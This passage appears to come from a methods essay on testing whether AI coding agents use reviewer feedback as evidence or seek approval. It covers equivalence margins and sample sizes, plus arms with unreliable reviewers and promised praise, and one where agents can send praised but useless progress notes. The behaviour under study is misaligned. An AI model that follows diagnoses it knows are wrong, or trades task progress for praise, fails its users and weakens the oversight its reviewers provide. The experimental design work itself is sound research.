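With 820 problems, one run per arm and the variances assumed above, the interval for the one-point difference would be −1.9 to +3.9. That would rule out a five-point effect but not a three-point one. If tone has no effect, the experiment would need about 2,500 problems with one run per arm, or 650 with five runs per arm, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a three-point effect.

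A small effect can be statistically significant and still fall within the bounds. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four models' scores differed detectably between the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, within the chosen margin of 10.

The conclusion can depend on the equivalence margin, so the experimenter has to set the margin before seeing the results. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used a five-point margin fixed in advance. One system was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within that margin, but equivalence with Opus 4.6 held only with a seven-point margin.

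To claim that tone has no effect, the experimenter must compare praise and blame with a neutral message as well as with each other, since both did worse than neutral wording in Liu and colleagues' study. The agent must also have noticed the tone, or equivalent results would be weak evidence about how it responds to approval.

### Testing for evidence or reward

These contrasts still don't show whether the agent pursues approval. To test that, the experimenter can add an arm that tells the agent whether the reviewer's reliability has changed. The agent first reads several accurate comments from a reviewer. It is then told either that the reviewer still gets 90 in 100 diagnoses right or that the reviewer now gets only 10 in 100 right. Then it receives a new diagnosis. To keep both statements true, the experimenter prepares two sets of diagnoses, one with each accuracy, and compares the agent's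 responses only to messages that appear in both sets.

The experimenter instructs the agent to make the program pass the private tests and to ignore the diagnosis if it seems wrong, then measures how often the agent makes the recommended change. An agent that uses feedback as evidence should make the change much less often when the reviewer has become unreliable.

An agent that still follows the unreliable reviewer might want approval or might follow recommendations out of habit. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter can tell half the agents that the reviewer will praise the recommended change, and the other half that nobody will comment on the revision. If agents follow the unreliable diagnosis more often when they expect praise, the prospect of approval is affecting their choices. The experimenter should also ask the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, how likely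 the diagnosis is to be right, to check that the promise of praise hasn't changed that belief too.

In another arm, the agent can get praise without making progress. It has ten actions, which it can use to edit its program, run the program or send the reviewer a progress note. It knows that the reviewer praises every note, whatever it contains, and that notes don't affect the final result. An agent that uses feedback as evidence has no reason to send one.

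Agents may send notes out of habit, so the experiment needs a control group that is told every note will receive only the reply "Received." The experiment measures how many more notes agents send when the reply is praise. If they send more and solve fewer problems, they are giving up progress on the task for praise. If they don't send more, they may still seek approval that they have to earn.
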